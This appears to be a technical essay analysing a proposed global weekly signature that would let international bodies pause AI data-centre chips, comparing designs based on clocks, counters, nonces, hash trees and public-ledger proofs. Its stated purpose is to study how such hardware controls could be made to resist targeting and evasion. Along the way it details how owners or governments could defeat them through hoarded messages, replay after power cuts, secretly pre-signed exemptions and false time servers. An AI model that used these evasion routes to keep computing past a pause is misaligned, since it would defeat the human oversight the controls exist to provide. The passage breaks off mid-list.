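# Global authorization signatures for AI chips and whether they can single out a country or a firm

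## What the proposal is and what treating all chips alike would mean

A global authorization signature is a proposed control for artificial intelligence (AI) hardware. The largest AI models run on thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Each of these chips would stop computing unless it received a fresh signed message every week, and the message would be the same for every covered chip in the world. The bodies that sign the message could pause all covered chips by withholding it. In theory, they could not stop only the chips of one country or company, or keep one army's chips running while all the others stopped.

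The best-known version comes from Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, in *d/acc*, an essay that argues for developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. He describes the idea in a few paragraphs, with little engineering detail. His sketch leaves open the choices that would determine whether chips are still treated alike once they have serial numbers, software updates and owners who must obey a government.

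### What Buterin proposed

The proposal responds to critics in the AI safety community. A year earlier, Buterin had urged people to speed up defensive technologies. The critics replied that this might work if there were fifty years to do it, but they expected human-level AI in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. Buterin therefore considered which regulation he would support if dangerous AI were perhaps five years away. His first choice is liability, which lets people sue whoever causes them damage. He would support regulating hardware only if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular".

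The hardware measure is meant to make it possible to cut worldwide computing power by about 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment, so that people have time to prepare. Industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a trusted chip that lets the hardware keep running only if it receives all three required signatures each week. The signatures would come from major international bodies, at least one of them without military affiliation. They would be "device-independent", so that nobody could in practice authorize one device without authorizing all the others. Buterin also suggests an optional cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

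Requiring all three signatures makes it much easier to stop the chips than to keep them running. Any one signer can halt every covered chip in the world by refusing to sign, and a signer who loses a key or misses a deadline halts them by accident.

The 90 to 99% target would also take a long time to reach. Buterin's proposal is for new hardware, so chips made before the scheme would keep working during a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's AI computing power doubles every year, that every new chip contains the control and that nobody retires an old one. Uncontrolled chips would then provide half of all AI computing power after one year and about 6% after four. A 99% cut would become possible only after six to seven years.

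Buterin favours the switch partly because it would do developers little harm until someone used it. The scheme would leave out consumer devices and let a few per cent of computing power escape, so it would not put kill switches in laptops or force small countries to take part. He counts the inconvenience of going online every week as an advantage, because it would make people resist any extension to consumer hardware. He also thinks that controls on hardware would go out of date less quickly than most rules. California's SB 1047 bill, for example, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 reached a high standard for about $6 million. The total supply of computing power has mattered through several generations of AI, and Buterin argues that cutting it ten- to hundredfold could decide whether people win or lose a fast contest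 with a runaway system.

Buterin gives two reasons for treating everyone alike. First, he regards militaries as the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects any government's safety rules to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. A legal order to shut down can accumulate such exemptions, but a hardware control that inspectors could verify at random would make them much harder to grant. His second reason concerns rivalry between states. He writes that export controls rest on trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and he objects to the plan of the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to race to a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits. If the world must limit people, Buterin would rather limit "everyone on an equal footing" and do the hard work of getting them to cooperate. He acknowledges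 that the switch has loopholes and that a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

Buterin discussed the pace of AI several times in 2026. Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that in February he argued for choosing a direction over "undifferentiated acceleration". In March he debated Guillaume Verdon, founder of Extropic and an advocate of going as fast as possible, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), which has a chapter on whether to slow AI down. The venture firm's main show reran the episode in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). According to a short summary by Coinlive, Buterin said that reaching artificial general intelligence in eight years would be safer than in four, but doubted whether humanity can choose. Frances (2026)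 reports that on 8 November he called a slowdown in the growth of computing power "quite net good". He argued that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, so waiting sacrifices little and leaves time to prepare for cyberattacks and biological risks. None of these accounts mentions signatures or a switch in the chip, and none suggests that he has withdrawn the idea, so the January 2025 essay remains the version to examine.

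### Keys, signatures and the chip's own software

Buterin gives no format for the weekly message. The simplest one that fits his description is a line such as "epoch 412: run" followed by the three signatures, where an epoch is one numbered week. We call this the authorization message. The gate is the part of the chip that checks the message and blocks computation without it.

A digital signature depends on a pair of matching numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The signer calculates the signature from the private key and a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that exact message. If a single character changes, the check fails. The calculation does not depend on who or what does the checking, so one signature works for any number of chips. An ordinary signature is therefore device-independent unless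 the signer includes something about a particular device in the message.

Signers usually sign a hash of the text, a short fingerprint of fixed length that a standard calculation produces from any file. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A hash tree reduces a long list to a single top hash by hashing every entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs. Anyone who has the top hash can confirm that an entry belongs to a list of a million using only about twenty other hashes, which makes hash trees useful for public logs. A nonce is a random number that a chip generates. Nobody could have prepared an answer containing the nonce before the chip generated it, so the answer must be new.

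Each week the data-centre operator would fetch the authorization message and pass it to the gate. The gate would allow another week of work if the three signatures verify against the public keys it holds and the epoch is later than the last one it accepted. Part of this process might run as firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip's own control functions. The manufacturer normally signs this firmware, and with secure boot the chip checks for that signature whenever it starts and will not run firmware that lacks it. Without secure boot, an owner could load firmware that has no gate.

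All this assumes that the signature method stays secure for as long as the chip is in use. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight large technology firms have urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, relays a warning from an industry group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware needs replacing. A gate with a broken method in its circuits would accept forged authorization messages until its owner scrapped the chip.

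### How an ordinary chip licence differs

The most detailed designs for chips that need permission to run start from the requirement to tell chips apart, rather than treat them all alike. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) develops a version of offline licensing, in which an AI chip computes only if it has an unused licence from a regulator. The design is meant to support export controls and make stolen or smuggled chips worthless.

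Petrie's licence is a small signed file. It contains the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) that the chip may use, the device ID of the chip it is for, and an ID for the licence itself. The example in the paper allows 10^15 cycles, which at 1.65 billion ticks a second, a plausible speed for such a chip, comes to about a week. When the chip starts up or exhausts its allowance, it looks for a licence in its permanent memory and makes four checks:

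- The device ID in the licence must match the chip's own.
- The licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before.
- The allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for example).
- The signature must fit the regulator's public key, which sits in the firmware.

If the licence passes, the chip records the licence's ID as used, adds the cycles to a meter and counts down. At zero it halts and looks for the next licence.

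Petrie then lists ways to cheat, including using the same licence on many chips. If chips had no device ID, or one that owners could easily change, an attacker could run thousands of them on a single licence. Petrie's remedy is a unique ID that is very difficult to modify. In Buterin's scheme, all chips are meant to share the same authorization, so the scheme needs no device ID and is simpler in this respect. Removing the device ID and its check from Petrie's licence, and replacing the licence ID with the week number, would produce something close to a global authorization message. The signatures, the secure boot and the chip's record of what it has already accepted could all stay.

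A licensing scheme can also pause AI chips worldwide. Petrie notes that regulators could delay licences broadly if very dangerous capabilities were discovered. They could refuse licences to a single owner by the same procedure, which Petrie counts as a benefit because it lets the regulator stop licensing chips that an inspection finds missing. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", but they build it from tools that identify chips and people, including offline licensing, a global chip registry and identity checks on buyers. Buterin wants a global pause mechanism that cannot single out particular chips or owners, but someone can want a global pause without that restriction.

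### A test for treating chips alike

A device-independent signature does not ensure that all chips are treated alike, because a gate could accept a general message and then check a hidden list of serial numbers before letting the chip run. The test therefore has to apply to the gate's decision. A gate is identity-blind if its decision depends only on the message and on how the chip has been used, not on which chip it sits in or who owns that chip.

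Computer security has a name for conditions of this sort, non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Roughly, a piece of information does not interfere with an output if changing that information, and nothing else, never changes the output. Write m for the message and h for the chip's history, meaning the messages it has accepted and the work it has done since. Write d for everything else that sets the chip apart: its serial number, its location, its owner, a device key that only this chip holds, a batch key that it shares with one production run or one customer's order. The gate's decision, run or stop, is then some function g(m, h, d), and the gate is identity-blind if

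g(m, h, d) = g(m, h, d′) for every message m, every history h and every pair d, d′.

Any value that a chip did not acquire through use belongs in d, not in its history. Otherwise, a factory could set a counter to a different starting value for one customer's order, and the gate could identify the customer from what looks like a record of use. A nonce also belongs in d, because two chips with the same history generate different random numbers. If a gate accepts only an answer that contains its own nonce, the signers can answer one chip's request and ignore another's. In Petrie's fallback for chips without secure memory, the chip sends a request containing random data and the regulator signs that request, so the scheme would fail the test even without a device ID.

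An example with four chips shows the difference. Firm P owns chips 1 and 3, and firm Q owns chips 2 and 4. Chips 1, 2 and 3 have identical histories. Chip 4 has just come out of storage, and nobody has yet loaded this week's message into it.

| Chip | Country and owner | Signers issue the general message | Signers withhold it | General message, but gates block country Y's serial numbers | Pause, but gates accept a special pass for firm P's chips |
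|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, firm P | runs | stops | runs | runs |
| 2 | X, firm Q | runs | stops | runs | stops |
| 3 | Y, firm P | runs | stops | stops | runs |
| 4 | Y, firm Q | stops until someone loads the message | stops | stops, even with the message | stops |

A scheme that can only issue or withhold the message passes the test. Chip 4 is idle at first while the others run, but any chip with its history would be too, and it starts as soon as someone loads the message. The block on country Y fails because only one of chips 1 and 3 runs, even though they have the same owner, history and message. The special pass also fails, because the operators of chips 1 and 2 can both load it but it works for only one of them.

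A selective shutdown of country Y's chips and a selective exemption for firm P's chips both rely on the same defect in the gate, which is that some message can make one chip run while leaving another chip with the same history idle. If the signers issue that message in an ordinary week, when both chips would normally run, they shut down the second chip. If they issue it during a pause, when both would normally be idle, they exempt the first. Nobody can therefore build a gate that allows only harmless exemptions. If the signers can exempt hospitals during a pause, they can also stop everyone except hospitals in any other week.

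Someone who can only block the message from reaching chips can stop those chips, but cannot make any chip run during a pause, because that requires a valid message or a way around the gate.

Several parties might try to single out particular chips. The signers choose the text, so they could add a condition that only some chips meet. They could also sign a general message during a pause and secretly give it to one favoured owner. An identity-blind gate would accept that message, which is why Buterin's optional proof of publication matters. The manufacturer puts the keys into the chip and signs the firmware, and Petrie warns that a thief with the firmware key, or an employee under someone's influence, could make altered firmware look legitimate. For state attackers, Ansari worries most about a backdoor added during design, packaging or fabrication, since it would spread through an entire production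 run, while probing or editing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible. The government of the country where the chips are located can order an owner to switch them off without touching the gate. A network operator can delay or block the message on its way to one region. The identity-blind test covers only what happens inside the gate, so a scheme can pass it and still leave a government or a network operator able to stop particular chips.

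### How ready the hardware is

Ansari rates twenty hardware controls on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Hardware off-switches are rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Remote disablement, where a chip slows down or stops if nobody renews its authorization, gets the same technical rating, but Ansari considers it politically speculative because of objections over sovereignty. Ansari also rates as speculative a requirement that several parties sign for a training run before it starts, which has no prototype either.

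Buterin's scheme has no entry of its own. It combines an off-switch with a group of signers, so most of the open questions Ansari lists for multi-party control also apply to it: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signer does not respond, and how to choose the signers. The other open question, the delay that approvals add to the start of each training run, hardly matters for a weekly message. A circuit that can already check one signature needs only a small addition to check three. The chip is therefore probably about as far off as other off-switches, and the institution needed to run the scheme is probably further off.

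Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls in general, and that it would then take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have them. If work had begun when the paper appeared in April 2026, the switch would be ready between late 2031 and early 2034. In Buterin's scenario of January 2025, dangerous AI was perhaps five years away, which would mean early 2030.

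A firmware implementation would be quicker. Petrie estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, and thinks offline licensing could reach both new and already sold chips within about a year. The chips would need firmware verification, secure permanent memory and a counter that prevents a return to older firmware (rollback protection). Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has all of these. Firmware could also support a general message, which needs fewer checks than a licence. Petrie concedes that such a system would be open to physical attack. The manufacturer could also end the equal treatment of chips by signing a different update.

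The most detailed hardware design in Ansari's survey is also Petrie's, from a separate paper. It scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which shuts off a piece of essential logic when its allowance runs out. At about 40,000 transistors a block, 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or half a per cent. Ansari finds that budget tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. The blocks also generate nonces, which suggests that every authorization would have to answer one particular chip. A version that accepts a global message, regardless of the chip's identity, would need some other way to recognise that the message is new.

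## How a chip tells this week's message from an old one

Authorization messages are public, so anyone can save a copy of "epoch 412: run", and its three signatures will still verify years later. The chip's owner also controls everything that reaches the gate, including the network connection, the power supply and the order in which messages arrive. During a pause, the owner can send the gate any past message and block all current information from reaching it.

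If the signers never sign ahead of time, a gate can determine from messages alone the earliest date it could be, but not the latest. A valid message for epoch 412 proves that week 412 has begun, but not that week 413 hasn't, because the file stays the same whether the signers issue the next message or decide not to.

*RATS Arch & Terms* (Birkholz, 2023) describes the same gap in remote attestation, the procedure by which one computer proves its state to another. Some attestation systems send out a marker at the start of each new period. An attacker who drops the markers leaves the receiver stuck in an old period, and one who delays them can shift the receiver's timeline at will. A connection that detects missing or reordered markers still does not prevent delay. Birkholz's example of an attacker is a compromised router, but with AI chips the owner can also cause the delay and benefits from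 it.

The gate therefore needs something besides the message. It could have a trustworthy clock, keep a record of the messages it has used, or generate a nonce that the signers have to answer. A variant of the nonce design lets the signers answer millions of chips with one signature.

### A clock the owner cannot stop

A gate with a trustworthy clock accepts a message only during the week specified in it. Saved messages expire wherever the owner keeps them, so a chip taken out of a warehouse during a pause has no valid message to run on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests real-time clocks to keep owners from saving up licences and using them all at once.

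Ordinary clock inaccuracy hardly matters at this scale. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), which describes a protocol for fetching the approximate time securely, states that if a clock's rate is wrong by at most a fraction φ, then d seconds after being set it has gained or lost at most d × φ seconds. A clock that is wrong by one part in ten thousand would drift by about a minute a week and less than five hours in five years. The signers could ignore this drift if they let neighbouring weeks overlap by a day.

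Deliberate interference is harder to deal with, because a clock needs electricity and the owner supplies it. O'Gara and colleagues mention changing the environment or disturbing the power supply as ways to slow a clock down. An owner could also switch the chip off. Suppose the clock stops whenever the power does, and an owner puts a chip into storage in week 392. The signers begin a pause after issuing the message for week 412. When the owner switches the chip on again, its clock still shows week 392, so the gate accepts the messages for weeks 393 to 412 in turn, and the chip can run for 20 weeks into the pause.

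The clock therefore has to keep running while the chip is in a box. O'Gara and colleagues propose a battery inside a protected enclosure that lasts through reboots, shipping and storage. They also suggest several layers of batteries, so that if someone removes a large outer battery, a small inner one triggers a protective response after a delay long enough for normal maintenance. They present these ideas as topics for research.

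A clock's battery will sometimes fail without any tampering. If 1% of ten million chips lost their clocks in a year, 100,000 chips would sit idle until someone reset the date, and whoever was entitled to reset it could refuse. The factory has a similar power because it first sets the clocks. The true date is the same for every chip, so a gate that uses it can treat all chips alike, but each chip's clock can be wrong by a different amount. If the factory set the clocks in one customer's order a year ahead, those chips would reject every current message as out of date.

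### A counter and a metered allowance

A one-way counter records the last epoch the gate accepted, so the gate can reject older messages. The counter needs no battery. Like Petrie's licences, each new message authorizes a fixed amount of computation, which a meter tracks.

The closest parallel in internet standards work is *Epoch Markers*, a draft by Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026). A central service, the "Epoch Bell", sends the same marker to every receiver. The marker's arrival starts a new period, so receivers do not need their own clocks. One type of marker is a number that always rises, and the draft advises receivers to record the highest number they have accepted so they can recognise an old one. Like Buterin's message, the marker works for every receiver and does not identify any of them.

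Petrie's licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip in constant use at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use these up in about 6.8 days, then stand idle for between four and five hours until the next weekly message. At 1.2 billion cycles a second, the allowance would last more than nine and a half days. The signers would have to set the allowance high enough for the fastest covered chip, which would let slower chips run for more than a week on one message.

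They would also have to decide what happens to an unused allowance. The gate could add each new allowance to the remainder, or it could reset the meter to one week whenever it accepts a message. Resetting keeps the meter from ever holding more than a week, but an owner can still save the messages and use them in order, one a week. The gate will accept each one because its number is higher than the one before. Under either rule, a chip that last accepted message 392 can draw 20 more weeks of work from messages 393 to 412.

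The record of the last epoch must survive a power cut, and chips have little memory that an owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn out but never restore, but expects only tens or hundreds of them to be free. If the gate burns one each week, it will use 260 in five years. Monthly messages would use only 60, but a pause might then not take effect for a month. Flash memory holds far more, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that frequent writing wears it out and that an attacker could time a power cut to interrupt an update. They suggest adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the final value.

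New hardware could include more fuses. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), which describes a design for a stronger hardware version, estimates that 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years. Antifuses work like fuses but close a connection when burnt. Petrie adds that burning them takes a high-voltage source outside the security circuit, and an attacker might disable that source. The counter would then not advance, and the gate would accept the same message again. To prevent this, a gate could check that the antifuse has changed before it grants the allowance.

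A counter also needs a starting value. If a chip left the factory in week 412 with its counter at zero, its owner could use all 412 messages issued so far to run it for almost eight years. The factory must therefore start the counter at the current week, but if it can choose the value, it can choose different values for different customers. It might start a favoured army's chips at zero and a disfavoured firm's at 1,000, which would make the firm's chips reject every message for the next eleven years. It would be better for the factory to load the newest public message into each finished chip through the same gate that the owner will use. The counter would then take its value from the message, so no worker or customer file would need to supply one.

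### What an owner could save up for a pause

The counter's main weakness is hoarding, which means keeping chips or messages unused so the chips can run after authorizations stop. Suppose ten million covered chips exist, and their owners keep one million of them switched off for the 20 weeks before a pause without loading those weeks' messages into them. When the pause starts, the other nine million chips stop within about a week, but the hoarded million can run for 20 weeks on those unused messages.

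If a tenth of the covered chips were running, the cut would be 90% for the first 20 weeks, the bottom of Buterin's range of 90 to 99%. Any chips outside the scheme would make the cut smaller. A 99% cut would require the world's hoards to total fewer than 100,000 chips.

The owners could also use the hoard more slowly. Its 20 million chip-weeks would keep about 385,000 chips (3.8% of the total) running throughout a one-year pause, or 192,000 (1.9%) throughout a two-year pause. The average cut would therefore be within Buterin's range but short of 99%. The effect also depends on who owns the running chips. If they all belonged to one developer or one army, that owner would have hundreds of thousands of working AI chips while its competitors had almost none, which is close to the military exemption that Buterin wants to rule out.

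An owner who hoards gives up a week of computing now for each week saved, which few firms would accept in normal times. But any one of the three signers can start a pause by refusing to sign, so a government with influence over a signer might know the date in advance and have its chips ready.

Some meters would allow hoarding even if chips never sat idle. A count of clock cycles roughly tracks how long a chip is in use, but the meter in Petrie's stronger hardware design counts operations. If a chip performs 80% of the operations its allowance permits, and its owner loads each message only after the previous one runs out, the chip falls further behind the calendar every week. After two years it is using a message almost 21 weeks old, and nothing in the gate shows this. If every owner did the same, a pause would have no effect for its first five months.

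Petrie recognises that owners could stockpile licences. The firmware paper's remedy is to make owners prove that their chips have used the old licences before the regulator issues new ones. Each chip would sign a report on its state with a device key, and the manufacturer would keep a list of the matching public keys. This remedy would not work for a global message, because it requires an identity for each device and depends on refusing new licences to owners who fail the check. Nobody can withhold a public message from one owner.

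An inspector could shrink an owner's hoard of unused weeks without identifying individual chips. Loading the newest message into a stored chip moves its counter to the current week and makes every earlier message useless to it, which leaves the owner with one week instead of 20. The inspector would have to find the chips first. A gate with only a counter cannot reject the old messages by itself, because it cannot measure how long it was off.

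### A nonce from every chip

The other way to rule out old messages is for the gate to send the signers a nonce, which they must include in what they sign. This proves that their signature is new, so the gate needs neither a battery nor a permanent record.

In Petrie's design, each of the thousands of security blocks in a chip controls a small operation, such as addition or the routing of data between parts of the chip. A block has no allowance of operations when the power comes on. To get one, it produces a 128-bit nonce from the unpredictable timing of a small circuit of about 70 transistors. A controller on the chip gathers the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner passes them to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence for each nonce. The block checks its licence against a public key built permanently into its circuits, adds the allowance to its meter and subtracts one for every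 operation.

The controller and the network don't have to be trustworthy, because each block checks the answer to its own nonce. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. An attacker also can't expect a nonce to repeat. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one with an existing licence at about 10^-25, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. But the factors behind that total multiply to about 3.6 trillion, so the chance is ten times smaller.

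Whether each answer adds to the meter or resets it matters much more here than with a counter. Petrie's blocks add to it, so an owner could leave a chip switched on but idle, request one licence after another and build up 20 weeks of allowance, although a power cut would wipe it out. Petrie's authorizer can ration licences because it can know whose chip each request comes from, but signers who don't know that cannot. If each answer instead resets the meter to one week, the owner can save at most that week and one unused answer to the block's current nonce. The owner cannot reuse old public messages, because an answer to one nonce is useless for the next.

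This freshness check also means that each answer works for only one block in one chip. If the signers leave a chip's request unanswered, the chip stops within a week, or immediately if it loses power. The network address or customer account that sends the request reveals the chip's owner, even though a random nonce does not. Petrie's alternative for blocks without a random number generator makes a chip even easier to single out, because its nonce consists of a permanent block ID followed by a licence counter. Two more variants, meant as a backup in case public-key cryptography fails, store a secret in each block and share it with the authorizer, who must know which block sent a request before answering it.

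Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of nonces, and warns that this may worry operators of data centres that keep their machines off the internet to protect secrets. With ten million chips and a thousand blocks in each, every signer would have to produce ten billion signatures a week, or about 16,500 a second. Keys used this often have to be on machines that are always connected, where they are easier to steal than a key that is taken out of a vault once a week.

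### One signature for ten million nonces

A hash tree removes most of that work. Roughtime uses one because a time server also has many clients that each need a fresh signed answer. Each client sends a request containing a 32-byte nonce. The server builds a tree from the requests and signs only the top hash and the time. Every client receives the same signature, along with its own path, the short list of hashes that connects its request to the top.

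Suppose there are four chips. Let L1 to L4 be the hashes of their nonces, and H the hash function. The tree's builder calculates A = H(L1, L2), B = H(L3, L4) and the top hash, R = H(A, B). The signers sign "epoch 412: run" together with R. Chip 3 receives the signed message and the path L4, A. Its gate hashes the chip's nonce to get L3, hashes L3 with L4 to get B, hashes A with B, and compares the result with the signed R. If they match, somebody must have put this chip's nonce into the tree before the signers signed.

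The path grows by one hash each time the number of chips doubles. Since ten million lies between 2^23 and 2^24, each chip would need 24 hashes of 32 bytes, or 768 bytes. The ten million bottom entries would take 320 megabytes and the whole tree about twice that, so an ordinary computer could rebuild and check it. Ladd and Dansarie limit paths to 32 hashes, enough for more than four billion requests. If a thousand of Petrie's blocks in each of ten million chips used separate entries, the ten billion entries would need paths of 34 hashes, so the gates would have to accept paths slightly longer than that limit.

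This part of the design has been used in practice, though at a much smaller scale. IESG's *Document Action* (2026) reports that the steering group for internet standards approved Roughtime as an experimental protocol in March, and the engineer who forwarded the notice says cloud and content-delivery networks already use it widely. *roughenough*, a Roughtime server, batches up to 64 requests by default, so a path needs at most six hashes. A weekly tree for AI chips would be more than 150,000 times as large, but there would be days to collect its entries.

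With batching, the signers sign one short message a week, much like Buterin's, but it works only for chips whose nonces are in the tree. Whoever builds the tree can leave chips out, and the gates in the other chips will not detect the omission, because each gate checks only its own path.

### Keeping the tree open to everyone

One safeguard is open submission, in which owners would post their entries on a public list before a weekly deadline and the signers would promise to sign only a tree that contains the whole list. Anyone could then rebuild the tree and show that an entry was missing. Junk entries would do little harm, since an entry that belongs to no chip switches nothing on and doubling the list adds only 32 bytes to each path. Large owners could also combine their chips into their own tree and post only its top hash, so a firm with 100,000 chips would need one line on the list.

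Open submission lets everyone see that the signers broke their promise by omitting an entry, but the firm's chips still stop at the end of the week. The operator of the list could also refuse an entry before it becomes public, and the owner would then need other evidence of having sent it on time.

Using several independent builders would help against a dishonest one. An owner could send each entry to five builders, and the chip would run if at least one included it and the signers signed that builder's tree. But either the signers would have to accept every builder's result, or someone would have to combine the results under one top hash. In both cases, the last party to handle the results could leave something out. A Roughtime client can choose another server from its list if one ignores its request, but Buterin's scheme requires all three signatures, so an owner can't replace a signer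 who refuses.

With blinded entries, the builder cannot tell whose chip an entry belongs to. The owner picks a secret random number r and submits H(nonce, r) instead of the nonce. Later the owner gives the gate r along with the path, and the gate repeats the calculation. This still proves freshness, because nobody knows a practical way to find an r that makes a new nonce match an old entry.

Blinding also protects against a dishonest manufacturer. A nonce that looks random could be a scrambled serial number that only the signers can read. Ladd and Dansarie warn that nonces that are not random can leak private data or make clients traceable, and Petrie notes that the integrity of a random number generator is hard to verify. The owner's r hides any such pattern. It does not hide the network address the entry came from, so owners would also need a way to submit entries anonymously.

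Blinding keeps the tree's builder from singling out owners to exclude, but the builder can still favour owners who reveal which entries are theirs. An army could privately tell the builder which entries are its own, and during a pause the signers could sign a small tree containing only those. Even if the law or the chip forced them to publish the signed message, other owners could not use it because their nonces would not be in the tree. Blinding would then make matters worse, since the public could see that somebody had an exemption but not who. A plain message for all chips avoids this problem because every owner can use it once it is public.

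### Separating the date from the permission

A chip can use a nonce to check the date without needing its own permission message, if different bodies supply the date and the permission. The gate would accept only the plain weekly message, which is the same for every chip. To find out which week it is, the chip would send a nonce to a group of independent time servers whenever it powered on, then count its own cycles to keep time until the next check. The clock would not need a battery, since the chip could always ask again. The chip would discard any answer that took too long, so an owner could not collect a date today and use it months later.

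Time servers issue no permissions, so they could not sign an exemption for anyone, but they could send false dates. If enough of them sent one army's chips a date in week 412 after a pause had begun, those chips would keep accepting the last message. To detect false times, a Roughtime client queries at least three servers run by different parties and goes through the sequence twice, making each new nonce by hashing the whole previous reply together with a random number. If the times contradict each other, the signed replies prove that at least one server was wrong. But this check relies on the client's operator to expose the error, and the army would have no reason to report it.

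The number of servers that must agree determines whether it is easier to exempt chips or to block them. If the gate required matching dates from any three of twenty servers, a government could exempt its chips by getting three servers to give false dates. If it required eleven, the government would need eleven, but ten servers could block a chip by not answering. Blocking one particular chip would be hard as long as the servers could not identify it, and Roughtime leaves client identifiers out of its messages to protect privacy.

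The arrangement would still fail the strict test for identity-blindness, because two chips with the same message and history could receive different answers from the time servers. It would also need servers whose keys remain trustworthy for the life of the chip. Ladd and Dansarie state that the current version of Roughtime will not be secure against quantum computers, so a gate with Roughtime's signature method built into its circuits would have the same obsolescence problem as a gate that checks the weekly message.

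| Design | Freshness | Hoarding | Room for targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock with a protected battery | Good while the clock keeps the right date | The rest of the current week | The factory can set clocks differently, and whoever resets a dead clock can refuse |
| One-way counter with a metered allowance | Rejects used messages but accepts late ones | Every message since the last one the chip accepted, 20 weeks in the example | None in the weekly message, but the factory could choose different starting values |
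| Nonce from every chip | The signature must be newer than the nonce | At most about two weeks if answers reset the meter, much more if they add to it | The signers can ignore any chip whose owner they recognise |
| Batched nonces | The signature must be newer than the nonce | The same as for separate nonces | The builder can leave chips out, and the signers can sign a private tree during a pause |
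| Plain message with the date from time servers | Good while enough servers are honest | The rest of the current week | Enough servers acting together can ignore a chip or give it a false date |

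## How a chip can check that the message was published to everyone

The signers could give an army a secret exemption that passes every freshness check. Suppose that in week 411 they sign the messages for the next 52 weeks, from "epoch 412: run" to "epoch 463: run", and give them to one army. The 156 signatures take up about 15 kilobytes, at 96 bytes each. The signers then announce a worldwide pause. Other owners run out of messages within about a week, while the army loads one a week and keeps computing for another year. A clock in the gate would not prevent this, because the army loads each message in the week it was signed for. With nonces, the signers could still exempt the army, but they would have to sign a new message for it every week.

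The gate in this example still accepts the same messages on every chip, whoever owns it, but the other owners don't have the messages. If the gate also required Buterin's optional proof of publication, the army would have to publish a message before using it. Every other owner could then copy the message and restart their own chips too.

An army with 52 signed messages could still end the pause for everyone by posting one of them after the signers had changed their minds. The gate could make messages signed a year ahead useless by requiring each message to contain a number that nobody knew before that week, such as the hash of a recent block on the blockchain.

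### The theory behind it

*Fairness in an Unfair World*, a 2017 paper by Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, used public records to solve a similar problem. Several parties who distrust each other want to compute a joint result from private data, such as the winner of an auction, so that either all of them learn it or none do. Richard Cleve had proved in 1986 that no protocol can guarantee this for every computation if most of the parties may cheat, because whoever learns the result first can quit before the others learn it.

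In Choudhuri and colleagues' protocol, the parties compute only an encrypted result. Decrypting it requires a proof that somebody posted a particular string, the release token, on a public bulletin board. A cheater therefore has to post the token to read the result, and the post gives everyone else what they need to read it too. Buterin's scheme uses a week of computing in place of the encrypted result.

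This works only if nobody can erase an entry or forge a proof of posting, and if everyone can read the board. Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* that consortium blockchains restrict who can read and write. If the signers' governments ran a ledger that only they could read, a gate might accept its proofs, but no other owner could copy the message.

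One version of the 2017 method uses trusted hardware that works much like a gate. A program in a protected part of an Intel processor receives the token and the proof from a computer that a cheater may control, and decrypts the result only if both are valid. In 2019, *Giving State to the Stateless*, by Kaptchuk, Green and Miers, extended the idea to devices that do not take their next step until their host computer has published something. Such a device cannot force its host to publish, but it can stop working until the host does, which is enough for a gate.

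The device that Kaptchuk and colleagues describe has no trustworthy clock, so a malicious host can show it an old copy of the ledger with proofs that are still valid. They make this harmless by fixing the inputs and random numbers for each step, so that a repeated step gives the same output and the attacker learns nothing new. This solution does not work for AI chips, because an owner who replays an old authorization message gains another week of computing and can use it for anything. A gate that checks publication therefore still needs a separate way to recognise old messages.

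### Following Ethereum from inside a chip

*Crypto-fed Computation* describes an earlier chip lock that relied on a ledger. Chips would pay for their computing by destroying tokens in a digital wallet. Its author was unsure how the hardware could confirm the payment in a way an attacker couldn't fake. Blockchain developers solve this problem with light clients, which are programs that follow a ledger without storing or checking all of it.

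Ethereum's ledger depends on validators, computers whose owners deposit some of its currency, ETH, and earn rewards for checking and signing blocks. Ethereum's *Altair Light Client* specification sets out a procedure for phones and other devices with little capacity. For an authorization message, a check based on it would go as follows:

1. Somebody sends the message and its three signatures to an agreed place on the ledger, and a validator includes them in a block.
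2. The block gets a short header containing the top hashes of several hash trees. Changing any entry in the block would change the header.
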